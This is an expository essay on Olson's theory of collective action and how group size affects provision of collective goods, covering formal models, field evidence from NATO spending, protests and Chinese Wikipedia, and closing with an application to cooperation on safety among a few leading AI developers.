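Lobbying also may not have a fixed cost. Olson says that an organization meets more resistance once its demands seem excessive. A rebate of $20,000 per owner costs the treasury $100,000 when there are five owners and $20 million when there are 1,000, and officials would probably fight harder to avoid the larger bill. If the cost of the campaign rose by only a third, from $15,000 to $20,000, no owner would gain by paying for it alone. Even at $60,000, four owners could share the cost, each paying $15,000 and making $5,000. Whether those four can agree depends on the cost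 of organizing them.

### Beneficiaries or contributors?

Olson ties the cost of organizing to the size of the group, while Oliver and Marwell tie it to the number of contributors. They accuse him of a "floating conception" of the group, in which "group" sometimes means everyone who would benefit and sometimes the people who have to act together.

The four owners would together gain $20,000. Suppose it costs $500 to bring each person into an agreement. If only the four contributors have to agree, organizing costs $2,000 whether the rebate benefits 20 owners or 1,000. If every beneficiary has to agree, organizing 40 owners costs the whole $20,000, and organizing 1,000 costs $500,000.

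Olson allowed that a subset of the group might be enough, but he argued that organizing one is harder in a larger group because the subset's members are more difficult to find and will keep bargaining with everyone else to spread the burden.

The second reason is weaker. Four owners who can already profit from the campaign will bargain with the other 996 only while they expect to gain by it, and they can stop at any time. Bargaining may therefore delay the campaign, but its expense need not prevent it.

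How hard it is to find the right people depends on who joins as the group grows. Suppose an organizer asks owners at random until she finds four who will pay.

| Owners | Owners willing to pay | Average number she must ask |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 801 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 |

If the newcomers are all unwilling, Olson is right that the search for willing members gets much harder. If they are as likely to be willing as the original members, group size hardly matters. The search is shorter still if willing people know one another, as Oliver and Marwell expect.

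When a good needs nearly everyone to contribute, it makes little difference whether we count the whole group or only the people who must contribute. Cook and Karp give the example of a shared pasture with too many cattle. A few herders who limit their own herds will not save the grass if everyone else carries on. The number of people who must cooperate therefore grows with the group, and so does the work of organizing them. Taylor, who is sceptical of much of Olson's argument about size, accepts that organization costs rise with numbers in very many cases.

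### Some of the good or enough of it?

In setting out his test, Olson writes that whether a group gets any of the good matters more than how much it gets. In footnote 68 he applies a stricter standard, saying it would not be quite right to describe a large group with so little of the good as acting in its own interest.

Olson's critics mostly use the more lenient standard and ask whether anyone will provide the good or how much the group supplies in total. Chamberlin used this standard without disputing that the shortfall grows with group size.

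The choice of standard doesn't matter if the group can use only one unit, such as a single connection to a computer network. It matters for the rebate, which could be one cent on the dollar or two. If one owner has paid for the first cent, and a second cent would be worth another $20,000 to each owner but cost another $25,000, no owner will pay for the second cent alone.

| Owners | What each receives from the first cent | Net gain the group misses by not winning the second | Missed gain per owner |
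|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20,000 | $75,000 | $15,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $19,975,000 | $19,975 |

Each owner gets the same rebate in both groups, so the large group does just as well by the lenient standard. It does far worse by the strict standard, missing 266 times as much potential gain. Most of that difference is due to more people going without the second cent. The missed gain per owner rises by only a third, since the cost of the second cent would be spread over more people. The total therefore shows how much the group could gain by organizing, but it exaggerates how much worse off a typical member of the large group is.

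### What would settle each dispute

The evidence needed differs from one dispute to the next, and for the last of them evidence can settle only part of the question.

| Point in dispute | Olson's answer | The critics' answer | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each member gain less as the group grows? | Usually, because each has a smaller share | Not if the good is nonrival | What existing members receive from the same good before and after others join |
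| Does the good cost contributors more in a larger group? | Large groups want more expensive goods | Often not, especially when the good is a law | Spending on similar campaigns for laws that benefit few people and many |
| How often would one member of a large group gain by paying alone? | So rarely that the case is trivial | Often enough to matter | Costs and largest individual gains for a fair sample of goods that groups want, including goods they never got |
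| Whose numbers raise the cost of organizing? | Everyone who benefits, even if a subset could supply the good | Only those who contribute | Organizers' costs in campaigns with equal numbers of contributors but different numbers of beneficiaries |
| Do larger groups contain more willing contributors? | Even a subset is harder to find in a larger group | Yes, if newcomers resemble existing members | The number of people willing to make large contributions in groups of different sizes |
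| Is it success to supply some of the good? | Not if the amount is far below the best one | Yes, when the question is whether people act at all | None can settle the meaning of "success", but comparing the value of one more unit to all members with its cost would show whether the group has enough |

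## Later models: competing groups, repeated dealings and thresholds

The property owners in the rebate campaign have no opponents and campaign only once, and each knows what the rebate is worth to the others. Later models drop these simplifications. Group size still matters, but whether it helps or hurts depends on details that got little attention in the early debate, such as how quickly effort becomes burdensome and whether anyone can notice a missing contribution.

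### Groups that compete for a prize

Suppose a city has $100,000 for tax rebates and will give all of it to either ten shopkeepers or 1,000 homeowners. The winners divide it equally, so each shopkeeper would get $10,000 or each homeowner $100. Both groups lobby, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total lobbying effort.

Esteban and Ray analyse contests of this kind. Each member decides separately how much effort to give, taking everyone else's effort as fixed. Let p be the group's chance of winning, A the total effort of all the groups, and w what a member receives if the group wins. A member keeps adding effort, a, until a little more would cost as much as it could be expected to bring:

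v′(a) = (1 – p)w/A

Here v′(a) is the marginal cost of effort, or the cost of giving slightly more. The term 1 – p appears because extra effort helps a group less when it is already likely to win.

The result depends on how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. Let α be the percentage by which marginal cost rises when effort rises by 1%. Then α is 0 if every hour or dollar costs the same as the last, 1 if total cost is proportional to the square of effort, and 2 if it is proportional to the cube.

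A homeowner has a hundredth of a shopkeeper's stake, but there are a hundred times as many homeowners. If we first ignore the 1 – p term, a homeowner with quadratic costs gives a hundredth as much effort as a shopkeeper, because marginal cost is proportional to effort. The two groups therefore give the same total. With cubic costs, a homeowner gives a tenth as much, so the homeowners' total is ten times the shopkeepers'. If α is 0.5, a homeowner gives a ten-thousandth as much, and the homeowners' total is a hundredth of the shopkeepers'. Including the 1 – p term narrows the gap between the totals but does not change which is larger.

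The table shows the homeowners' chance of winning. In the last column, the prize is a nonrival good, such as a law that is worth the same to every member of the winning group, whatever the group's size.

| α | Rival prize | Nonrival prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear cost) | 1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 82% |
| 1 (quadratic cost) | 50% | 91% |
| 2 (cubic cost) | 82% | 96% |

A group's size therefore doesn't affect its chance of winning when costs are exactly quadratic and the prize is wholly rival. If costs are any more curved than that, the larger group is more likely to win, even though its members divide the prize. Esteban and Ray prove this for any number of groups, both when comparing groups within one contest and when one group grows while the others stay the same size.

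Many prizes are partly rival. Suppose winning also brings every member $100 worth of simpler paperwork, and α is 0.5. Under Esteban and Ray's condition, extra members help a group once the nonrival part makes up at least 1 – α, or half, of what each member receives. This happens at 1,000 members, when each member's share of the money has fallen to $100. Growth reduces a group's chances up to that size and improves them beyond it. Whenever α is above zero and the prize has any nonrival part, growth eventually improves a group's chances.

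Olson's result returns when costs are linear and the members must divide at least part of the prize. Esteban and Ray think money can come close to this case. If a firm can borrow as much as it likes at a fixed rate, each extra dollar of lobbying costs it the same. Time is different, because each hour given to a cause makes the remaining hours more valuable. For people who cannot easily borrow, money behaves more like time. Esteban and Ray therefore expect broad lobbies in disputes over welfare or job training, where people give their time, and narrow ones in disputes over tariffs, where firms give money. They do not test this. They also point to the maxim "divide and conquer", which would be bad advice if small groups were more effective. This is weak evidence, because a ruler who splits his opponents may also set them against each other.

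Members of the larger group can win more often and still end up worse off than members of the smaller one. With cubic costs, the homeowners win 82% of the time, but each nets only about $82 on average, while each shopkeeper nets about $1,724. Esteban and Ray prove that members of larger groups always do worse when the prize is wholly rival and better when it is wholly nonrival.

The homeowners' advantage also comes from a very large number of very small efforts. In this example, a homeowner's effort costs her about half a cent and adds about one and a half cents to her expected rebate, so a stamp would cost more than she gains by taking part. This is why small participation costs can undo the advantage of size when a good is rival enough, as Pecorino and Temimi found.

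A larger group may have another advantage if its members' efforts complement one another, as the work of speakers, drivers and stewards does at a march. Ten people cannot easily replace a thousand by each working a hundred times as long. *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts* (Cheikbossian and Fayat, 2018) showed that the larger of two groups can be more successful if efforts are complementary enough relative to the rivalry of the prize.

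### Campaigns that happen every year

People who deal with each other repeatedly can make their contributions conditional. Suppose the property owners spend $15,000 on a campaign every year and split the bill equally. Each dollar they spend wins every owner 67 cents, so each receives $10,000. No owner acting alone would spend a dollar to get back 67 cents. But the owners could agree to keep paying as long as everyone else has paid, and to stop for good if anyone fails to.

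An owner who considers cheating compares a gain now with losses in every later year. He weighs them by his discount factor, the value he puts today on a dollar received next year. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which he keeps paying.

| Owners | Gain from not paying this year | Loss in each later year | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $2,500 | 0.5 |
| 10 | $500 | $8,500 | 0.06 |
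| 1,000 | $5 | $9,985 | 0.0005 |

More owners make cooperation easier here, because each has less to save by cheating and more to lose if the campaign ends. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, proved more generally that if the amount of the good stays fixed and members' demand for it does not depend on their income, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation falls to zero as the group grows.

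But a larger group would normally want more of a nonrival good, so each member's payment might not shrink. In the earlier example, where members have $100 each and value the good and private spending equally, they do best by giving $50 each, whatever the group's size. Even so, the discount factor needed for cooperation falls from 0.5 for two members to 0.35 for ten and 0.11 for 1,000, because members of a large group lose so much if cooperation breaks down. Pecorino likewise found that cooperation can survive in very large groups when the amount of the good adjusts to the group's size.

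Pecorino (2001) used the same measure in *Market Structure, Tariff Lobbying and the Free-Rider Problem* to study industries that lobby for tariffs. Olson's theory suggests that cooperation should become harder as an industry becomes less concentrated, but Pecorino found that some decreases in concentration have ambiguous effects on cooperation.

These results counter the claim that conditional cooperation must fail in large groups, but they depend on a threat that is hard to carry out. A thousand owners have to notice one missing payment of $15 and respond by abandoning a campaign worth almost $10,000 a year to each of them. They would all do better by agreeing to overlook it, and an owner who expects them to do so has no reason to pay. In Olson's latent group, nobody notices a missing contribution, so Pecorino's model leaves out the feature that Olson thought decisive. Bendor and Mookherjee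 (1987) studied repeated cooperation with imperfect monitoring and found that conditional strategies worked less well in large groups.

### Repeated contests between groups

In *The Collective Action Problem*, Cheikbossian (2009) modeled two groups that compete repeatedly for a rival prize. The groups have linear costs and divide the prize in proportion to their efforts. If the shopkeepers and homeowners compete this way, the homeowners' share of the $100,000 depends on which group's members cooperate with one another.

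| | Shopkeepers act separately | Shopkeepers cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners act separately | 1% | 0.1% |
| Homeowners cooperate | 91% | 50% |

Cooperation is worth far more to the homeowners than to the shopkeepers, who already get 99% when neither group cooperates. A homeowner is also more tempted to cheat than a shopkeeper, because she receives so little of what her effort wins. Cheikbossian found that, if the rival group's behaviour stays the same, adding members to a group increases the penalty for a breakdown in cooperation faster than it increases the temptation to cheat.

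The larger group can make the penalty harsher still if everyone expects the shopkeepers to start cooperating once cooperation among the homeowners breaks down. The homeowners' share would then fall from 91% to 0.1% instead of 1%. With this threat, the larger group can sustain cooperation over the same range of discount factors as the smaller one. This doesn't guarantee that the larger group will cooperate, since the shopkeepers could equally be the group that does. Both groups can cooperate at once only if their members care almost as much about the future as about the present.

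Cooperation that helps a group in such a contest may be wasteful for everybody else. The two groups together spend about $99 on lobbying if neither group's members cooperate, but $50,000 ($25,000 each) if both groups' members do, which is half the value of the prize.

### When a missing contribution can go unnoticed

Members may be unable to tell whether somebody withheld a contribution or had nothing to give. *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) models a group in which each member can contribute only some of the time, and nobody else knows when. One contribution is enough for the whole group. Members see only whether the group got the good, and if it did not, they all stop contributing for a while.

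One of their examples is a file-sharing network. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of finding a rare file each week. Sharing it costs the finder $1 and brings him nothing, but it is worth $10 to every member who didn't find it. A finder may share anyway, because he wants the network to be working in the weeks when he finds nothing. If he doesn't share, the others will notice only if nobody else found the file. The table assumes that sharing stops for good after a week in which nobody shares a file.

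| Members | Chance that nobody else has the file | Lowest discount factor that sustains sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | None is high enough |
| 3 | 81% | 0.63 |
| 9 | 43% | 0.36 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.96 |

With two members, the network is hardly worth preserving, because the other member seldom has anything to share. Adding members makes it more valuable, but also makes it more likely that someone else will cover for a member who cheats. In this example, the added value outweighs the greater chance of cheating unnoticed until the network has about nine members.

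Adding members does not always help at first. If sharing brings the sharer nothing, Wang and Zudenkova's condition implies that enlarging a group beyond two does nothing but harm when people are able to contribute more than half the time and the cost is low enough. Two members can then already rely on each other fairly well, so a third adds little except another person to whom the others can leave the work.

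Wang and Zudenkova also consider groups that avoid duplicate contributions by calling on members in a random order. This makes cooperation easier, but for a wide range of costs, adding members still helps cooperation in small groups and hurts it in large ones. Repetition sustains cooperation in both their model and Pecorino's, but the results differ for very large groups because a missing contribution is always detected in his model and hardly ever in theirs.

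### How many contributors can a large group find?

Some goods require a minimum number of people to take part, as a petition or demonstration may. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study a group of n members that gets a good only if at least m of them act. The good is worth v to each member. Each member knows only their own cost of acting, which can be anywhere from almost nothing to more than v. All members decide at the same time, and those who act bear the cost even if too few others join them.

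A member's action matters only if exactly m – 1 others also act. He therefore acts if

his cost < v × (the chance that exactly m – 1 others act)

When m is large, this chance is at most about 0.4/√m. Only members with costs below roughly 0.4v/√m will act, so the share who act is at most a constant divided by √m. The group needs a share of m/n to succeed, so m/n can be no larger than that bound, and m can be no larger than a constant times n^(2/3).

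Battaglini and Palfrey prove that if m, the number of contributors a group needs, grows more slowly than n^(2/3), an unorganized group's chance of success can approach 100% as it gets larger. If m grows faster, nobody takes part beyond some finite group size, and the chance drops to zero. So when a group becomes eight times as large, the number of contributors it needs can rise at most about fourfold if the group is to keep a chance of success. The table shows roughly how many contributors a group can require before nobody will act, assuming the good is worth 80 cents to each member and costs are spread evenly between zero and $1.

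| Members | Most contributors it can require | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 220 | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,700 | 0.5% |

A large group can thus find more contributors than a small one, as Oliver and Marwell argued, but a smaller share of its members will contribute. If a cause always needs contributions from 5% of the people it would benefit, it will fail in a large enough group.

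Battaglini and Palfrey find that large groups almost always succeed if m stays fixed, whereas Nöldeke and Peña find the opposite for identical members. The results differ because a larger group in Battaglini and Palfrey's model is likely to include more people who can act at almost no cost. Their rule depends on such people. If acting cost everybody at least 10 cents in the example above, nobody in a large group would take part if success required more than about ten others to join in.

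Differences in members' costs become a disadvantage when a group needs nearly everyone to contribute. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke studied a task that succeeds unless more than a fixed number of people shirk. If everyone has the same low cost, each member becomes more likely to contribute as the group grows, although his expected payoff falls. If costs vary as they do in Battaglini and Palfrey's model, a large group will almost certainly contain too many people who would rather go without the good than contribute.

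### What an organization adds

Battaglini and Palfrey ask how much an organization can achieve if it can neither force people to act nor pay them. Suppose an event needs three helpers from a group of ten and is worth 50 cents to each member, and helping costs each of them up to $1. If the organization chooses three people at random, nobody expects to lose, since even a member with a cost of $1 has only a 30% chance of being chosen. But someone whose cost is above 50 cents will refuse if chosen, so the plan works only if the organization can compel members to help.

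A voluntary organization can instead ask who is willing to help. If at least three people volunteer, it picks three at random, and if fewer do, it asks no one to help. No effort is wasted, and more people volunteer because they know they will have to help only if there are enough volunteers. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that, in large groups, no other arrangement without force or payment does much better.

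The n^(2/3) rule still holds with an organization. If the required number of contributors grows faster than n^(2/3), the chance of success approaches zero, but much more slowly than without one. In one of their examples, the good is again worth 80 cents, and the number of contributors required rises from about 18 in a group of 200 to about 500 in a group of 10,000. Groups of 200 or more have no chance of success without an organization, but a group of more than 10,000 with one still succeeds over 20% of the time.

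This supports Olson's view that organization matters most for groups too large to succeed without it. It also supports his argument about taxes, since Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that societies of tens of millions need a government that can compel people to contribute. But Olson thought a latent group would get nothing without coercion or private rewards, while in their model a group of several thousand can have a reasonable chance of success with only a list of volunteers. Somebody still has to draw up that list, and when Battaglini and Palfrey let members decide whether to form an organization, they found that the larger the group, the more the good must be worth to each member before an organization forms.

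## What field evidence shows about group size

A fair test of Olson's thesis would vary only the number of people who want a good. Field researchers can rarely do this, because large groups usually want different goods from small ones and contain different kinds of people. Most of the evidence therefore bears on only part of the dispute, and some studies cited by one side also fit the other side's argument.

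### Committees, partnerships and shareholders

Olson cites 1951 research by John James as evidence that small groups act more effectively. James found that in various public and private institutions, the groups that took action were much smaller than those that did not. In a large bank, the action-taking groups averaged 6.5 members and the others averaged 14. US Senate subcommittees averaged 5.4 members and House subcommittees 7.8.

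Olson explains this by treating a sound decision as a collective good for everyone at the meeting. A member who studies the issues beforehand does all the work himself, but in a large meeting his preparation has little effect on the result. He is therefore likely to prepare less than he would if the decision were his alone.

James was not testing this theory, and his figures don't show that size caused the difference. The bank's secretary wrote that committees should be small when the bank wanted action and fairly large when it wanted opinions. If the bank chose each committee's size to suit its task, a committee of 14 that took no action may have done what the bank asked. Small committees can also hold discussions more easily, which is a matter of planning rather than incentives.

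James also counted the people who act rather than those who benefit. A subcommittee of five senators, for example, may write a law that affects the whole country. Oliver and Marwell argue that a few contributors can provide a good for a large group, so small committees are consistent with both their theory and Olson's.

Olson also mentions an experiment by A. Paul Hare, in which groups of five boys generally performed better than groups of twelve. Hare set the sizes himself, so the groups' performance can't have determined their size. But each boy in a group of twelve had less time to speak, so the result doesn't show that boys in the larger groups made less effort.

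Business partnerships are closer to Olson's theory. In a firm of five equal partners, a partner who earns the firm an extra $10,000 keeps $2,000 of it. In a firm of 100 equal partners, he keeps $100. Olson thinks this is one of several reasons why large partnerships seldom last. Someone who owns a tiny fraction of a large company also gains little by working to remove bad managers, because most of the benefit goes to other shareholders. Olson notes that most attempts to remove a company's managers come from people who want to take their place, which is a private reward.

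These examples support Olson on a point his critics already accept. Partners and shareholders have to divide a profit, which is a rival good, and Oliver and Marwell agree that larger groups do worse with such goods.

Olson's historical evidence is weaker. He cites the sociologist George Homans, who observed that every civilization except the modern Western one had collapsed, while society had always held together at the level of the tribe or small group. But this compares particular civilizations with small groups in general. Individual tribes and villages have broken up too, and there have been so many that some were bound to survive.

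### Riots and campus protests

Oliver and Marwell begin their paper on group size with evidence against Olson's thesis. In a 1970 study of riots by Black Americans in the 1960s, Seymour Spilerman found that a riot was more likely where the Black population was larger, and wrote that "nothing else appears to matter". In 1969, Scott and El-Assal found that the number of students at a college was the only significant predictor of demonstrations and other disturbances.

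To explain the college result, Marwell suggested that the same small proportion of students may be ready to demonstrate at every college, but that a demonstration needs some minimum number of them. If one student in 500 is ready and it takes 20 to start a demonstration, a college would need about 10,000 students to have one.

| Students at the college | Expected number ready to demonstrate | Chance of having at least 20 |
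|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 20 | 53% |
| 20,000 | 40 | Nearly 100% |

The two studies are hard to reconcile with the view that large groups do nothing. But a larger population would have more riots even if size didn't affect how people cooperate, because it has more occasions for them. Suppose each block of 100,000 residents has an independent 10% chance of a riot each year, whatever the size of their city. A city of a million would then have a 65% chance of at least one riot a year, compared with 10% for a town of 100,000.

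Both explanations predict more protest at larger schools, so that pattern alone cannot show which is right. Comparing a large university with several small colleges that have the same total enrollment could help separate them. If Marwell is right, ten colleges of 2,000 students each should have almost no demonstrations among them, while a university of 20,000 should have them regularly. If size only creates more occasions for protest, the ten colleges together should have about as many demonstrations as the university.

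Large cities and universities also differ from small ones in ways that are hard to measure, such as how quickly news of an incident spreads. And a riot may not be an attempt to supply a collective good, since someone who joins out of anger, or to steal from a shop, has a private reason to take part.

Even if these problems had no effect, the studies would show only that larger groups are more likely to act at all, not what share of the group took part or whether it got enough of what it wanted. The same is true of Oliver and Marwell's observation that women and Black Americans have produced much larger movements than Armenian Americans or people with paraplegia. A movement that attracts 1% of 20 million people has 200,000 members, twice as many as one that attracts 20% of 500,000, even though people in the smaller group are 20 times as likely to join.

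### Who pays for NATO?

Military alliances provide better figures because governments publish what they spend. Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that larger allies would bear a disproportionate share of the burden. To test this, they ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies and by the share of output they spent on defence, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. On this measure, 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and –1 means one is the reverse of the other.

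The result was 0.49 for 1964 and 0.635 for 1960, both statistically significant. Differences in income per person did not explain the pattern. Portugal was the largest exception in 1964, with the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest share spent on defence. Its military campaign in Angola, which counts as a private aim under the theory, may explain this. Without Portugal, the 1964 result rises to about 0.73.

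Olson and Zeckhauser's most persuasive evidence concerns NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. Each ally paid a negotiated percentage of the cost of any addition. The theory predicts that small allies will not hold back under this arrangement, and they did not. Relative to national income, Norway's share of these costs in 1960 was about seven times as large as that of the United States, and the correlation between allies' relative shares and their national incomes was –0.54. The same countries shared costs very differently under different rules, which makes it hard to attribute the American defence burden to American generosity. But Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge another explanation, which is that the facilities were in continental Europe, where they brought in foreign money and eventually became the property of the host countries.

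They found a similar but weaker pattern in United Nations contributions and foreign aid. Among 97 UN members, larger economies paid a larger share of their assessed contributions in 1961, with a correlation of 0.40. Larger donors also gave a larger share of their income in foreign aid, with correlations of 0.77 in 1960 and 0.44 in 1962, although the 1962 figure covered only 12 countries and could have arisen by chance.

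These tests all compare large and small countries within an organization, without changing the number of members. They therefore test the "exploitation" of the great by the small, not whether 30 allies supply less defence than 15. Hardin, Oliver and Marwell also expect members with unusually large stakes to contribute the most.

Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, found that the link between economic size and defence burden among NATO allies had faded to insignificance. He attributed this partly to Greece, Turkey and Portugal pursuing private aims, and partly to growing cooperation among the other European allies. The pursuit of private aims fits Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. The growing cooperation goes against their assumption that each ally decides separately, but fits Olson's later view that small groups can bargain their way to a better outcome.

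*Free-riding in alliances* raises a more basic objection to the original test. Large countries have wider military interests, so they may spend a larger share of their income even if nobody is free riding on them. An American fleet in the Pacific, for example, raises the US defence burden however much Belgium spends. The paper therefore proposes looking at how spending grows over time instead of at its level.

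Joshua Alley's *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021) extended the question to 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. According to a summary by PoliSciData, he found little evidence that members with a small share of an alliance's combined GDP free ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), where Alley was a research associate, suggests that allies may bargain over contributions, or that the security an alliance provides may be only partly a public good. An average across so many alliances could still hide free riding in the few that, like NATO, offer members strong common protection.

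The evidence on whether alliances reduce military spending at all is just as mixed. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* reports that researchers have found positive, negative and null relationships and argues that the result depends on how allies bargain.

### NATO spending in 2026

The latest figures look very different from those of 1964. The table combines Olson and Zeckhauser's data with NATO estimates reported in Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026). The earlier figures are shares of gross national product and the later ones of gross domestic product, but the two measures differ little for most countries.

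| Ally | Share spent on defence in 1964 | Estimated share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 3.17% |
| Germany (West Germany in 1964) | 5.5% | 2.69% |
| United Kingdom | 7.0% | 2.56% |
| France | 6.7% | 2.22% |
| Italy | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Belgium | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Greece | 4.2% | 3.65% |
| Portugal | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Poland | Not a member | 4.68% |
| Lithuania | Not a member | 5.33% |

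Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia, which have some of the smallest economies in NATO, now devote the largest shares of their economic output to defence. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian think tank, adds that Denmark, Norway and Sweden will all spend more than 3%. Denmark and Norway both spent a much smaller share than West Germany in 1964, but they now spend a larger share than Germany.

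The United States still pays somewhat more than its share. It has 52% of the allies' combined GDP but accounts for 60% of their defence spending, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. Some of that gap probably reflects American commitments outside Europe. The other allies are catching up. ICDS puts their share of the total at 42.7% in 2026, up from 30.3% in 2021.

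Olson and Zeckhauser could explain the Baltic figures. They wrote that a country on an enemy's border may value defence more than one farther away, and their exception for all-out war also covers times of exceptional insecurity. But if researchers count high spending by a large ally as support for the theory but attribute a small ally's to a sense of threat, spending figures alone can't test it. They would need a separate measure of how much each country values defence.

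Political pressure is another possible cause of the increase. In 2025 the allies agreed to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035, after President Trump had pressed them to do more. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) reports that spending by the European allies and Canada rose by nearly 20% in 2025. ICDS finds that 12 allies only just exceeded the old 2% target that year. If each country simply bought the amount of defence it wanted, so many would have no reason to stop just above the same round number. NATO publishes every member's figure, so a low contribution is easy to notice, as in Olson's intermediate group.

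Some of the increase may also not reflect greater military strength. Euronews (2026) cites economists at the consultancy Oxford Economics, who attribute part of the 2025 rise to accounting rules and point out that governments report their own figures and record spending when they pay.

### Why counting lobbies is not enough

Olson's main evidence on lobbying is that business had 825 of the 1,247 organizations in a congressional index. This evidence has a similar weakness. Business consists of many industries that want different laws, so it would have many lobbies even if large and small groups could organize equally easily. The index also counts an association of a dozen firms and a federation of a million farmers as one organization each.

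Comparing industries is more informative, but researchers have to decide what "small" means. Suppose two industries could each gain $1 million from a change in the tax code, and a campaign to win the change would cost $300,000. One industry has five equal firms. The other has 101 firms, one of which makes half the sales while the other hundred split the rest equally. Each firm's gain is proportional to its sales.

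| | 5 equal firms | 101 unequal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the largest firm | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Largest firm's result from paying alone | –$100,000 | +$200,000 |
| Fewest firms that could share the cost and profit | 2 | 1 |
| Concentration index | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The last row gives the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's share of sales. By this measure, the industry with 101 firms is more concentrated, and it is also more likely to lobby.

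A finding that concentrated industries lobby more would therefore not show that industries with fewer firms lobby more. It would support both Olson's point about the largest member's share and Oliver and Marwell's point about unequal groups. To test the effect of numbers, a researcher would have to compare industries whose largest firms have similar amounts at stake but whose numbers of other firms differ. Even then, Pecorino's model of tariff lobbying showed that the theory may not give a clear prediction.

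Researchers also have to separate lobbying for a whole industry from lobbying for one firm. A company that lobbies to win itself a government contract is not supplying a collective good. Firms in concentrated industries may be larger and lobby more for themselves, which would make them look better at collective action than they are.

### The block of Chinese Wikipedia

The Chinese government created a much better test in 2005, when it blocked access to the Chinese-language Wikipedia from mainland China. Contributors elsewhere could still edit, but their group had suddenly become smaller through no choice of their own.

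If contributors outside the block had behaved like the members in Chamberlin's model, they should have contributed more. In the earlier example, cutting a group from ten members to five raises each member's gift from about $9 to about $17. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these contributors instead reduced their contributions by an average of 42.8%.

With a fall of this size, total contributions shrink by a much larger share than the group does. Suppose 100 editors each make ten changes a week and a block removes 40 of them. The other 60 would make 600 changes if they carried on as before, but only about 343 if each cut back by 42.8%. The encyclopedia would then lose about two-thirds of its weekly changes after losing 40% of its editors.

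Zhang and Zhu attribute the fall in contributions to social benefits. They argue that contributors enjoy working for and with other people, and that this enjoyment increases with both the amount they contribute and the size of the group. They also found that people who valued these benefits more cut back more after the block.

This is direct evidence against the claim that people always give less in larger groups, the first of the four meanings of "larger groups do worse". An encyclopedia article is almost perfectly nonrival, so it is the kind of good that Olson's critics had in mind. But the result does not confirm their models, because Chamberlin also expected each member to give less as a group grew, and Oliver and Marwell assumed that each person's contribution was roughly fixed.

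Olson might reply that social benefits are selective incentives. He could then still hold that members of a large group need some private reason to contribute, which the high union membership after *Janus* didn't disprove either. But he thought social incentives worked mainly in small groups. On Chinese Wikipedia they apparently became stronger as the group grew, so a large group could motivate its members without fines, insurance or other incentives that an organizer had to pay for.

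The study's main weakness is that the block changed more than the number of contributors. It also removed many readers, and writers may lose interest when fewer people will see their work. Editors often respond to one another's changes, so losing the mainland contributors may have left the others with less to correct and extend. Zhang and Zhu's explanation could account for the effect of losing readers, but not the effect of having less material to work on. People may also react differently to suddenly losing colleagues than to belonging to a group that was always small.

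Laboratory researchers can avoid these problems by setting group size and the return on each contribution separately. Isaac and colleagues report that an earlier experiment found more free riding in groups of ten than in groups of four only when the increase in size also reduced each member's return from a contribution. Their own large groups did not give less than their small ones.

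## What each view predicts for a few leading AI developers

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and the heads of several of them say everyone would be safer if all the companies took more care. Whether Olson's theory predicts that such a small group will cooperate depends on the collective good in question, and the same is true of his critics' theories.

Anthropic and OpenAI are the leading developers, but neither is far ahead. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also called xAI) are close competitors. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

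By Olson's definition, the group that would benefit from safer AI includes nearly everyone alive. The companies are only the members most likely to contribute. But they also form a small group with interests of their own, because a disaster caused by one could bring lawsuits, harsh laws or worse on all of them.

### How scholars have applied the theory to AI

In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed the scattered literature on the subject and found it poorly grounded in the social science of collective action. They distinguished cases where a developer's own interest matched the common interest from cases where the two conflicted, and discussed government regulation, private markets and self-organization by the people involved as remedies.

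Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked more closely at companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, and identified five things that make cooperation more likely. A simple condition for two companies contains all five. Let p be the chance that the other company takes care. Let a be a company's payoff if both take care, b if it alone does, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. Taking care is then the better choice if

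pa + (1 – p)b > pc + (1 – p)d

A company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts its rival more (a higher p), gains more when both are careful (a higher a) or loses less when it alone is careful (a higher b). It also has more reason to cooperate if it gains less by exploiting a careful rival (a lower c) or if the outcome is worse when neither is careful (a lower d).

Askell and colleagues' recommendations included that companies work together on shared research problems and open more of their work to oversight. Joint research changes a and b, while oversight mainly changes p.

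None of this settles whether five developers should cooperate better than fifty, so the predictions below for research, restraint and law are inferences from Olson and his critics, except those attributed to a named work on AI.

### Shared safety research

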